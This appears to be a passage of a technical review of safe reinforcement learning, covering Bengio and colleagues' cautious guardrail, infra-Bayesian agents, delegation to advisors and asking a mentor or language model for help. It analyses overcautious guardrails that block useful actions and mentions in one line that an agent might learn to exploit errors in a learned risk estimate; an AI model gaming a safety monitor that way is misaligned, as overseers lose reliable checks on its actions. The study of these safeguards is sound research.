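The strict guardrail does not relax quickly enough as the agent learns. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail drops a hypothesis only when it is about 20,000 times less likely than the leading one. If two hypotheses differ by 1 in the average they predict for an arm, dropping the less likely one takes around 20 pulls of that arm. An episode has only 25 steps, and pulling an arm with two features gives no information about the other eight features.

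At larger values of $\alpha$ the guardrail keeps too few hypotheses. With $\alpha=0.1$ and equal weights, it keeps only ten of the 1,024, and an arbitrary tie-break decides which ten. Bengio and colleagues also ran 10,000 separate episodes in which the agent pulled arms at random, without vetoes or explosions, and counted how often the estimated harm was at least as high as the true harm. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least $1-1024\alpha$, which is about 90% at $\alpha=0.0001$ and drops to zero at about $\alpha=0.001$. For larger $\alpha$ the actual frequency was well above this guarantee.

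For large $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of actions whose true risk was 50%, even though the overall frequency was good. The good frequency came from less dangerous actions, such as an arm with no features on the list, for which no hypothesis can predict less than the true harm. An average over all actions is therefore a poor measure of how the guardrail handles the few actions it exists to stop.

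In this small bandit, the guarantee covered only settings that were nearly useless. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They also say that finding the kept set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone, and that an agent might learn to exploit errors in a learned estimate of risk. Neither of these last two problems arises with 1,024 hypotheses, because a program can go through them all.

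### Hypotheses that leave something open

A longer list would not help if no list a computer can handle contains the real world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world is far more complex than any agent in it. They instead propose hypotheses that make only partial predictions. Such a hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions. At each step, the outcome may come from any distribution in the set, and which one may depend on what the agent has done before. A household robot could use fixed probabilities for how objects move and a wide set of distributions for what people do.

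This is the main idea of infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies it to bandits in which each arm has a fixed but unknown set of distributions, and proves regret bounds for some classes of hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent.

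The agent's beliefs consist of affine measures, or a-measures. An a-measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories (here it need not be the true environment), $\lambda\ge0$ is a weight and $b\ge0$ is a fixed offset. If $f$ gives the total reward of each history, the a-measure assigns it the value

$$a(f)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$$

A set $\Psi$ of a-measures is called an infradistribution. Its lower expectation is the lowest value that any member gives:

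$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f]=\inf_{a\in\Psi}a(f)$$

The agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. It can combine hypotheses in two ways. A classical mixture averages them with prior weights, as in Bayesian inference, and a Knightian mixture puts them all in one set without weights. (Knightian uncertainty gives no grounds for assigning probabilities.) If one hypothesis values a plan at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, a classical mixture with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.66, while the Knightian mixture gives 0.1, the lower of the two values.

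### An update that remembers the other branch

When something happens, Bayes' rule discards the futures in which it did not. The infra-Bayesian update keeps their value in the offset. Let $L$ be 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 on the rest, and let $g$ be the reward over whole histories. Each a-measure changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

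The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible. The second part adds the expected reward, under this a-measure, from the histories now ruled out. The agent then shifts and rescales the whole set so that the lower expectation is 0 for a reward of 0 and 1 for a reward of 1.

The purpose is to stop the agent from changing its plan for no good reason, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does in the two-room game. In that game, a bet on a coin flip gives 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails under model 1, and the reverse under model 2. The pessimistic agent plans to bet, but after seeing the coin it takes a safe 0.4 instead.

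An infra-Bayesian agent that planned to bet either way would reason differently after heads. Under model 1, the lost tails branch was worth half of 0.1, so the offset is 0.05. Under model 2 it was worth half of 0.9, and the offset is 0.45. Before rescaling, the values are:

| | Bet | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.5\times0.9+0.05=0.50$ | $0.5\times0.4+0.05=0.25$ |
| Model 2 | $0.5\times0.1+0.45=0.50$ | $0.5\times0.4+0.45=0.65$ |
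| Lowest | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The agent keeps betting, as it planned. Rescaling shifts and stretches all the values alike, so it does not change their order. If the set contains a single a-measure, the offset is the same for every choice and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, but the agent needs to store only a few of them. It can ignore any a-measure that gives a higher expected value than another member whatever the rewards are, and any that is a weighted average of others. The remaining a-measures are the corners of the set, and they determine it much as a polygon's corners determine its shape. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners, and the agent only has to update the ones it has stored. For a bandit arm with rewards of 0 and 1, it can also reduce the history to two counts: how many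 times it pulled the arm and how many of those pulls returned 1.

As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent. In four two-armed bandits with matching random seeds, the two agents behaved identically.

### A bandit with known limits and unknown probabilities

The first experiment tests worst-case choice with two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a reward of 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent knows these ranges. Within them, the probabilities can change in any way at every step, including ways chosen to reduce the agent's reward, so past results don't reliably predict future ones.

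The infra-Bayesian agent stores the limits directly. The worst case is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so it always pulls arm 2 and averages at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with classical agents that were each certain that the probabilities were at one corner of the allowed range. For example, an agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 always pulls arm 1.

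Regret here is how much less an agent earns than it would from the better arm. Arm 2's largest regret is 0.3 per step, when the true probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. Arm 1's is 0.5 per step, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore has the lower worst-case regret. If all allowed values are equally likely, its average regret is also lower, at about 0.03 per step compared with 0.13.

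The comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent, since few designers would make an agent completely certain of one corner. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. They claim only that the limits alone do not determine which prior a Bayesian agent should use.

Worst-case reward and worst-case regret are also different goals. If the world's probabilities are fixed before the agent's choice is known, an agent that pulls arm 2 with probability 5/8 and arm 1 otherwise has an expected regret of at most 0.19 per step. That is lower than 0.3, but its guaranteed reward falls from 0.4 to about 0.36. Appel and Kosoy avoid the mismatch by measuring regret against the best guaranteed reward, which is 0.4 here, so arm 2 has no regret by their measure.

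### What caution saves and what it costs

The second test includes a possible catastrophe. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better and a Knightian mixture for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents give the risky world a prior probability instead. One kind of Bayesian agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and the other uses Thompson sampling.

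| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
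| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The figures fit runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. Under these assumptions, each pull of the trapped arm yields 9.6 less reward on average than the other arm, and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world yields 0.4 less than the better one. A median of 609.6 corresponds to about 63 pulls of the trapped arm. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior apparently keeps pulling it until the first catastrophe, then switches. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls of the trapped arm is 63%, close to the 65% observed.

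When nearly every world is safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret is almost the maximum possible. It learns which arm gives more reward and then avoids that arm for the rest of the run. Over 100 steps it collects a total reward of about 30, while the best policy would collect about 70.

The median understates the Bayesian agent's regret in this setting because it leaves out the rare risky world. If one world in a hundred produces a regret of around 600, the agent's mean regret is roughly 7 rather than 0.4, which is still far below 40. Given these payoffs, avoiding the better arm improves expected reward only if more than 4% of worlds are risky, since $0.04\times9.6=0.96\times0.4$.

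The same calculation shows that the Knightian mixture adds little here. A Bayesian agent that gives the risky world any prior above 4% also prefers the worse arm, at least at the start. The agent that failed gave that world a prior of 1% when its true probability was 99%. A designer who had thought of the catastrophe but had no idea how likely it was would probably have chosen a higher prior, such as 50%. With the infra-Bayesian agent, the designer doesn't have to choose this prior, because the agent behaves as if the danger were certain.

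### Newcomb's problem

Aryal and colleagues also tested a case where the environment depends on the agent's policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an open box contains \$1, and a closed box contains \$10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor's accuracy is $q$, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $10q$ and taking both has an expected value of $11-10q$, so taking only the closed box is better when $q$ exceeds 0.55. The agent chose the better policy both above and below this threshold.

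Ordinary methods can fail here. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent that learns the value of actions can settle only on a policy whose every action is optimal given that policy. One-boxing fails this condition, because an agent that the predictor expects to one-box would earn \$1 more by taking both boxes. The infra-Bayesian agent evaluates whole policies instead. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no unquantified uncertainty to guard against. The result is evidence for evaluating policies, but not for or against taking the worst case.

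### Was the truth ever missing?

The exploding bandit does not test what happens when the true hypothesis is missing from the guardrail's list, because the program always draws it from that list. Bengio and colleagues show theoretically why this matters. Suppose a coin is fair, but the guardrail's list contains only coins that land heads 70% or 30% of the time. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between these two by 7/3. After 100 tosses, ten more tails than heads would be unremarkable, yet it would favour the 30% coin by nearly 4,800 to 1. If heads means harm and $\alpha$ is 0.001, the guardrail then drops the 70% coin and estimates the risk at 0.3 when it is 0.5. More data would not help, because the posterior keeps swinging between the two wrong hypotheses forever.

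The set-valued hypothesis "between 30% and 70%" includes the fair coin, and its worst case of 0.7 is a valid limit on the risk. This weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, because Appel and Kosoy still require the world to stay within at least one of the agent's sets. In the bandit with known limits, if arm 2 gave a reward only 10% of the time, the guarantee of 0.4 would fail and the agent would keep pulling that arm.

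Aryal and colleagues come only slightly closer to testing the harder case. In principle, the bandit with known limits allows worlds that no fixed pair of probabilities describes, but the simulations used fixed probabilities, set at the worst corner of the range for each agent. A Bayesian agent with a prior spread over the whole range could have learned those probabilities from experience. The classical agents failed because their priors did not let them learn. In the trap bandit, every agent's hypotheses include both the safe and the risky world. One agent's prior of 1% was wrong, but that agent recovered after its first catastrophe.

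A fairer test would delete the true list from the guardrail's 1,024 hypotheses, or let the bandit's probabilities drift in response to a Bayesian agent that can learn. Neither paper reports such a test. The infra-Bayesian program also handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. It cannot yet plan over several steps, so it could not play the two-room game, where its update would make the clearest difference.

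In theory, worst-case choice need not lose as much reward as it did in the trap bandit. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis will also exploit a friendly world. If one hypothesis describes that world more tightly and guarantees more reward, the learner must eventually earn about that much. For some problems, their regret bounds grow with the square root of the number of rounds, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a technical post on the theory, calls the general guarantees currently provable for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak". Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret grows in proportion to time.

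To earn more in a safe world, a learner has to find out that the world is safe, and in the trap bandit only pulls of the suspect arm provide evidence of this. Neither experiment has a mentor who could make those pulls, although Bengio and colleagues suggest one as a remedy for overcaution. A Bayesian agent that started with a 50% probability of a risky world and learned only from the rewards would need to see about 316 pulls without a catastrophe, more than three times the length of a run, before that probability fell below 4%.

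## Asking for help in restricted settings with finite-time bounds

Traps rule out any regret bound in general environments. A mentor makes such bounds possible in simpler environments, even where some mistakes are permanent. Vanessa Kosoy proved one for environments with finitely many states. Benjamin Plaut and co-authors proved others for environments where the agent may never see the same situation twice. Other researchers have given neural networks a helper and measured the results, without proofs.

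### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies finite Markov decision processes. The agent knows the reward in each state but not where actions lead. It starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, each describing both the world and the policy of an advisor, who serves as the mentor.

In every state, the advisor must never take an action that reduces the best value achievable in the long run, and it must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$. It can otherwise perform poorly.

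Since the advisor never enters a trap, any action it might take is safe. The agent therefore takes an action $a$ in state $s$ on its own only if

$$\upsilon^k(a\mid s)>0\quad\text{for every hypothesis } k \text{ it still holds,}$$

where $\upsilon^k$ is the advisor's policy under hypothesis $k$. If even one hypothesis predicts that the advisor would never take the action, the agent delegates. Mentee, by contrast, cannot infer where the traps are from its mentor's choices.

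The full algorithm has four steps:

1. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, draw one hypothesis from the posterior and find the best policy for it.
2. At each step, take that policy's action if it passes the test above, and otherwise let the advisor act.
3. Update the posterior on the new state and on the advisor's action, if there was one.
4. Drop every hypothesis whose posterior has fallen below a threshold $\eta$, and rescale the rest.

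If the agent drops the hypothesis it is following, it takes any action that passes the test until the interval ends, or delegates if no action passes.

Suppose a room has two doors. One leads to a high reward and back to the room, and the other leads to a trap. The agent can also wait. Two hypotheses disagree about which door is good, and both predict that the advisor waits 90% of the time and takes the good door 10% of the time. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the other rules out the door the agent would take, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent learns nothing until the advisor takes a door, which refutes one hypothesis. This takes ten delegations on average, after which the agent always takes the good door.

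The threshold $\eta$ lets the agent take small risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-billion posterior could make the agent delegate. But the threshold can also make the agent drop the true hypothesis, with an average probability of at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 9% for ten hypotheses and $\eta=0.01$.

### How much regret and how many delegations

Kosoy measures regret on a scale from 0 to 1, against the best policy from the starting state. If $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, then for a discount factor $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

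$$\text{regret}\;\le\;C\Big(N^6\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\epsilon+|\mathcal A|\big)(\bar t+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $\bar t$ measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and $C$ is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. Making it 10,000 times larger cuts the bound to a tenth and increases the number of delegations only about tenfold.

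The bound is too loose to be informative for short horizons. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\bar t=1$, it stays above 1 until the horizon exceeds about 64 million steps, even if $C$ is 1.

An information argument limits the number of delegations. Whenever the agent delegates because of a disagreement, hypotheses with a total posterior of at least $\eta$ predict that the advisor will never take the proposed action, while other hypotheses, also with a total posterior of at least $\eta$, predict that the advisor will take it with probability above $\epsilon$. Watching the advisor therefore gives the agent at least about $\eta\epsilon$ nats of information on average. The agent can learn only $\ln N$ nats in total, so it delegates at most about $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$ times. Mentee's proof uses a similar limit on total information but gives no time by which Mentee's requests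 become rare.

This agent can also become much better than its advisor. In a bandit where every arm is safe, an advisor that chooses at random meets both conditions if $\epsilon$ is small enough. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have large regret, while Kosoy's agent approaches the best arm.

The algorithm's settings must be adjusted to the discount factor in advance. Kosoy analyzes the algorithm only for finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and reports no experiments with it.

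### Surviving every step

A finite list of states doesn't help an agent that never meets the same state twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does without such a list and begins with the simpler goal of avoiding catastrophe as well as the mentor does.

At step $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of surviving all $T$ steps, and regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's:

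$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality one observes whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

The usual criterion in learning theory, that the average loss per step go to zero, is too weak here. If the risk per step were $1/\sqrt T$, an agent running for 10,000 steps would face a 1% risk at each step, and its chance of surviving them all would be about $2\times10^{-44}$. An agent running for a million steps would be even less likely to survive, despite the lower risk per step. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as $T$ grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help also goes to zero.

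To act without asking, the agent has to transfer what it learned in one situation to another. The assumption that allows this is local generalization. For some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\|$$

If the mentor's action was safe in a similar situation, it is nearly as safe in this one. Each input is a point in an $n$-dimensional space and can encode anything about the situation.

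### Why asking is not enough

Even with local generalization, the goal is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. This means the agent is almost certain not to survive in a setting where the mentor certainly would.

The proof divides the input range from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections, and a coin toss in each section decides which of two actions is right. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of the section but dips to $1-L/(2f)$ in the middle. Asking in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent can only guess in sections where it has not asked.

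The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent can ask in all of them, and with too many, the dips are too shallow to matter. For example, with a million steps, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, at least nine tenths of the sections contain no question. In those sections the agent is wrong half the time, and each wrong action lowers its chance of surviving that step by 1/40,000 on average. Its chance of surviving all million steps is therefore at most about one in 77,000.

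The construction works because the mentor could be following any of $2^f$ unrelated policies. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is not too rich. They allow two measures of richness:

- The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination.
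- The Littlestone dimension $d$ is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the inputs can force on the best possible learner, when some policy in the class is always right.

The policies "operate if the spot on the X-ray is larger than $c$ millimetres" have VC dimension 1, because no such policy operates on a smaller spot and leaves a larger one alone. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite, since an adversary can always pick a size between the largest spot labelled "wait" and the smallest labelled "operate" so far. When the VC dimension is finite but the Littlestone dimension is not, Plaut and colleagues therefore also require the inputs to be $\sigma$-smooth, which means that an adversary may choose the distribution of the next input but can't make any set of inputs more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under a fixed baseline distribution.

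### The algorithm and its bounds

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a more general version of the 2024 algorithm. For two actions and smooth inputs it works as follows:

1. Replace the policy class with a finite list that approximates it, and give every policy on the list the same weight.
2. At each step, choose a proposed action at random, in proportion to the weight of the policies that favour it.
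3. Find the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If it is more than $\varepsilon$ away, ask the mentor, do what the mentor would do, and store the situation with the answer.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
5. In either case, with probability $k/T$, also find out what the mentor would have done, and divide the weight of every policy that was wrong by $e$.

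Suppose the program proposes to wait on a 3.1 mm spot, and the mentor once chose to wait on a 3 mm spot. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ mm, the two spots are close enough in size that the program waits. If it instead proposes to operate, and the nearest spot on which the mentor operated was 8 mm, it asks the mentor.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes. The distance check lets it copy an answer only from a situation at most $\varepsilon$ away, so local generalization limits the loss from each mistake to $L\varepsilon$, and the total loss is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes. In one dimension with $10^{12}$ steps, the paper's settings are $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and one random question per 1,000 steps. Ignoring constants, with $L=d=1$, the agent makes about 21,000 mistakes and loses at most about 0.02 in total.

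The table gives the order of growth of each bound, where $D$ is the largest distance between two inputs. When the Littlestone dimension is finite, the bounds no longer depend on $\sigma$.

| Result | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chance of survival | $\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$ | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\big(\frac d\sigma\log T+D^n\big)$ |
| 2025, summed risk | $L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}\big(d\log T+\frac1\sigma\big)$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}\big(d+\frac1\sigma+D^n\big)$ |
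| 2025, reward | $L\,T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}\big(d\log T+\frac1\sigma\big)$ | as in the row above |

Whether these bounds are useful depends on the dimension $n$. The next table uses only the power of $T$ in the 2025 bound on the number of questions.

| Dimension $n$ | Share of steps with a question, $T=10^6$ | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
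| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

Plaut and colleagues concede that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with recorded data, so that the agent wouldn't have to cover the whole space by asking for help.

Computing time is another obstacle. The 2024 algorithm may need a list of up to $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ policies, about $10^{46}$ for $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, and it updates their weights one by one. Neither paper reports an experiment.

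### From survival to reward

The last row of the first table covers the usual case, in which an agent has to earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. An agent that falls into a trap at the first step while the mentor reaches the best state has a regret of nearly $T$. Mentee's guarantee starts from the agent's current state, so it would not count this mistake.

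The proof uses the same algorithm. The agent never observes payoffs, so the bound on its summed risk holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probability of moving into any set of states. If the agent does nearly as well as the mentor for every such choice, it visits states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor would. Its regret in reward is then at most $T+1$ times the bound on summed risk. With the bound of 0.02 from the example above, the agent would lose at most about 2% of the largest possible reward.

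The transition probabilities must now satisfy local generalization too, so that copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar next states. Plaut and colleagues call the result the first guarantee of this kind for infinitely many states with irreversible actions.

### When a game-playing network asks for help

None of the neural agents below comes with a proof. They ask for help when unsure, but they use a signal from a neural network in place of the posterior or the exact distance.

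Trinh and colleagues tested the idea in CoinRun, the game where agents learn to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. They trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the far right, and a second agent, the expert, on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The first agent then played 1,000 levels like the expert's and could ask the expert which action to take next. It received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise.

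They first tried five rules based on the probabilities that the agent's network gives its possible actions. The agent asked when:

- its most likely action had a low probability;
- the action it had chosen had a low probability;
- the network's raw score for the most likely action was low;
- the raw score for the chosen action was low; or
- the probabilities were spread widely over many actions.

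Trinh and colleagues set each threshold from values seen in training, so they could control how often the agent asked. All five rules improved on playing without help, by about the same amount. But the agent asked mostly after it had missed the coin and reached the wall at the far right. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of the level.

They then used Deep-SVDD, a method that learns what normal observations look like and flags unusual ones. It was barely better than the five rules when applied to the screen image. It was clearly better than them when applied to the agent's internal representation of the screen, but still only about as good as asking at random. Random asking clearly outperformed the five rules, probably because it brought in the expert before the agent had gone wrong. The Mentee experiment had no comparison with random asking. In CoinRun, that comparison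 shows that the benefit came from the expert, and that using any of these uncertainty measures to decide when to ask was no better than leaving the timing to chance.

Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to hand over control. Both outperformed every other method, including the expert playing alone, so there were better moments to hand over control than the other methods chose. The table shows how often each program asked for help.

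| What the program could see | Coin on screen | No coin on screen |
|---|---|---|
| The screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first program asked for help when it saw the coin. The second asked near ledges, where the coin often was, apparently because the agent's internal representation contained no information about the coin. The agent could win during training by running right, so it did not need to represent the coin.

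The agent in these tests did not learn from the expert's actions, so it could not become self-sufficient. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for the wider problem of deciding when to hand over control. The benchmark uses simulated experts that the agent never interacts with during training.

### A language model in place of the mentor

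In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) replace the expert with a language model. Their agent crosses a grid of ice, gets a reward of 1 at the goal, and fails if it falls into a hole. They estimate its uncertainty by running its network 100 times with a random fifth of the units switched off, which approximates an ensemble with less computation. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the agent asks a Qwen2.5 model with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The prompt describes the nearby tiles and includes the agent's own choice as an "autopilot" suggestion.

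On new maps of the size used in training, help made almost no difference. On 6×6 maps, the agent averaged 0.93 alone and 0.92 or 0.93 with help. On 8×8 maps, help from the 3-billion-parameter model lowered the agent's average from 0.79 to 0.71.

The results were very different when an agent trained on 8×8 maps had to cross smaller ones:

| Map | Alone | 1.5 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
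|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5×5 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6×6 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7×7 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

In all of these tests the agent asked for help on every step, so the language model made every decision and the threshold never prevented a question. On the 7×7 maps used for choosing settings, the version with 32 billion parameters never asked and scored 0. The test scores show that a large enough language model can cross a small grid when given a description of the nearby tiles. They are not evidence that the agent asks selectively, although Monteiro and colleagues credit the combination of a trained agent and selective questions.

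A follow-up, *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), tests selective asking more directly, using tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. With the original prompt, the language model almost never changed the agent's action. A new prompt added a map of what the agent had seen, the places it had visited and its past actions. In a maze of four rooms, the agent then reached the goal in 70% of 100 episodes, compared with 53% when it acted alone. It asked on about a fifth of its steps and changed its action on about 2% of steps. In a task with a locked door, success rose from 89% to 93%, which could be chance. A language model that made every decision did about as well in the four rooms, so the main benefit of selective asking there was fewer calls to the model.

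A language model is also a weak substitute for the safe mentor that the theorems require. In *When to ASK*, language models that made every decision without the agent's suggestion scored close to zero on the test maps.

### Do the assumptions replace the learning?

A critic could object that the proofs above assume the hard part of safety instead of requiring the agent to learn it. Kosoy's agent starts with a list of hypotheses that includes the true world and the advisor's true policy, and it assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. If the advisor does something that every remaining hypothesis rules out, the posterior is undefined and the algorithm may do anything. The agent of Plaut and colleagues is given a class that contains the mentor's policy and can measure exactly how similar two situations are.

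Plaut and colleagues reply that some such assumption is unavoidable. Without local generalization, the payoff could be 1 for copying the mentor exactly and 0 for anything else. The agent could then never make a mistake, which they prove impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension. The agent therefore needs some way to transfer knowledge, but local generalization may still not hold in real situations. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference because it becomes intractable in complex environments, but they think it would be premature to abandon it.

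They also argue that the assumption is weaker than it seems. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or how situations are encoded, as long as it can tell how far the current situation is from earlier ones. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would not be similar, and a good encoding would place them far apart.

With that reply, the difficulty becomes finding a suitable measure of distance. One can always describe an encoding that separates situations with different correct actions, but the agent needs a detector that agrees with it. In CoinRun, for example, if the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin, two screens that need different actions can be represented by almost the same point, and no reasonable $L$ satisfies the condition. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar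 situations, which nobody has.

The algorithm runs without $L$, but anyone who wants to know how safe the agent is needs an estimate of it. In the one-dimensional example, the loss was at most 0.02 for $L=1$. For $L=1{,}000$, the same calculation gives a bound of 20, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

Plaut and colleagues defend relying on a mentor by arguing that if nobody can perform a high-stakes task safely, it may be better not to automate it. This is reasonable for surgery or driving, where competent people exist, but it excludes tasks that nobody has yet done safely.

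The objection is therefore largely right about safety, because in both settings safety comes from the mentor and from prior knowledge about how to interpret the mentor's actions. It is less convincing about skill. Kosoy's agent can start with an advisor that picks safe actions at random and learn from experience a policy close to the best one. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns when it can act without the mentor, but it never uses rewards, so it has no way to find a better policy than the mentor's.

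## Which guarantees hold once the model class is finite

Kosoy's agent uses a finite list of hypotheses that must include the true one. Cohen and Hutter also assume that their agent's class contains the true world, but they let the class be infinite. If the class is shortened, their guarantee that the agent matches the mentor still holds as long as the class contains the true world and the true mentor. Their guarantee that the agent is cautious about unprecedented events also requires many false worlds, which a short list almost never contains.

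### Matching the mentor with ten models

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value reaches at least the mentor's, and that the agent asks for help less and less often, for any countable class of world-models and mentor-models. This includes finite classes, so both guarantees hold with ten models of each kind if the true models are among them and the agent plans exactly. A finite class does not remove the problem with changes of plan, which occurs in the two-room game with only two world-models.

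The lifetime bound on prediction errors is also small for a short list of world-models. With ten equally likely models it is about 2.3, so the squared error can exceed 0.01 on at most 230 steps on average. Those steps can come at any time, and some may come only when the agent first reaches a new part of its world.

The truth must have positive prior weight, which it never has in a continuous class. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) show in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* how much can go wrong without it. Their learner repeatedly chooses a number $x$ and observes $y=\alpha+\beta x+\text{noise}$, where $\beta$ is now a slope. Its prior over $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is normal, so its model is correct, but no single pair of values has positive weight.

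Suppose the learner chooses $x$ to maximise the average of $y-x^2/2$, so that the best $x$ equals the slope $\beta$. If the truth is $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, the best choice is $x=2$, with an average payoff of 3. A learner that believes $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ chooses $x=1$ and expects $y=3$. The average $y$ is indeed 3, so nothing contradicts its belief, and its average payoff stays at 2.5.

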